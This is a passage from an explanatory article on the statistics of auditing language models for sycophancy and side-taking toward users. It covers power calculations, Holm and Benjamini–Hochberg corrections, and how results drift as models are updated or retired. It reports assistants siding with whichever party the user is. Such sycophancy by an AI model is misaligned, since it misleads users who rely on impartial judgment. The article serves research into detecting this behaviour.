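The same set could easily miss a smaller bias in a newer assistant. GPT-4.1's gaps had a standard deviation of about 7.9 in log-odds, so the smallest average gap the set can reliably detect is about 2.9. If an assistant had an average gap of 2 and the same spread, the test would miss its bias about half the time. In an evenly balanced dispute, that assistant would side with the user 73% of the time, whichever party the user was. Detecting its bias with 80% power would take about 123 disputes, and detecting a gap of 1 would take about 490.

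Tests that use one-word verdicts are even less sensitive. If a fifth of the 60 pairs flip, McNemar's test can reliably detect only a net shift of about 16 percentage points or more, roughly 11 flips one way and 1 the other. A null result from a test of this size would not be good evidence of impartiality.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers usually run more than one test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing *K* models with each other involves *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. For the 11 models tested in ELEPHANT, that is 55 comparisons. Even if all the models were equally sycophantic, about three of these comparisons would, on average, be significant at the 5% level.

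Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. These are the limits for four invented comparisons:

| p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
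| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so only the first result is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value within its limit and counts every result up to that point as significant, which here means the first three. Sharma and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for the four gender comparisons within each model. It suits a search for patterns worth following up, whereas Holm's method is safer if a single false finding of bias would do harm.

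Either correction should cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the final report. Correcting also requires a larger sample. With 20 comparisons, Holm's strictest limit is 0.0025, and detecting GPT-5 mini's net shift at that level would take about 690 pairs instead of 362.

### How long an estimate lasts

A precise estimate can go out of date quickly because developers change and withdraw their models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured this by having models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

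A year later, two of the four models in the first round had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Facchini sent it identical prompts and found that its biases had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones from 0.30 to zero.

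The strength of this evidence depends on the unit of analysis. When Facchini treated each call as independent, the fall in the preference for elite universities was significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.029). When the unit was the founder's name, with only 36 names, the corrected p-value was 0.585. None of the nine measured biases changed significantly on its own by that stricter standard, but a joint test of all nine still found a change (p = 0.005). The audit is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1's answers changed, but weak evidence about which bias changed. Facchini also could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model itself or only the way it ran.

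Some results changed much sooner. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a change that passed the stricter test. GPT-4.1's preference hardly changed over the same five weeks. Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash during this period, so an auditor who kept using the old name would have been testing a different model.

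The direction of the main bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, which covered models from five developers. If favouritism towards users behaves similarly, an old study might still predict which way a new assistant leans, but not how far. But Facchini did not test favouritism towards users. Christian and Mazor found that one instruction could make GPT-4.1 biased against its user, which suggests that the direction of this favouritism may be less stable.

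Developers' notice periods for changing or retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and developers did not keep to the promised period in either case Facchini could check. Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on a fixed schedule, and wants developers to identify the exact version with every answer. Researchers who test for side-taking can record the date and full model name, keep their prompts, and rerun them when a new version appears.

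Detecting a change between two dates takes more disputes than detecting favouritism on one date, because both estimates contain error. If two runs of Christian and Mazor's 60 disputes each had a standard error of 1.02 and the errors were independent, GPT-4.1's gap would have to change by about 4 in log-odds for a test to detect the change with 80% power. Using the same disputes on both dates should make smaller changes detectable, for the same reason that pairing helps within a single test.
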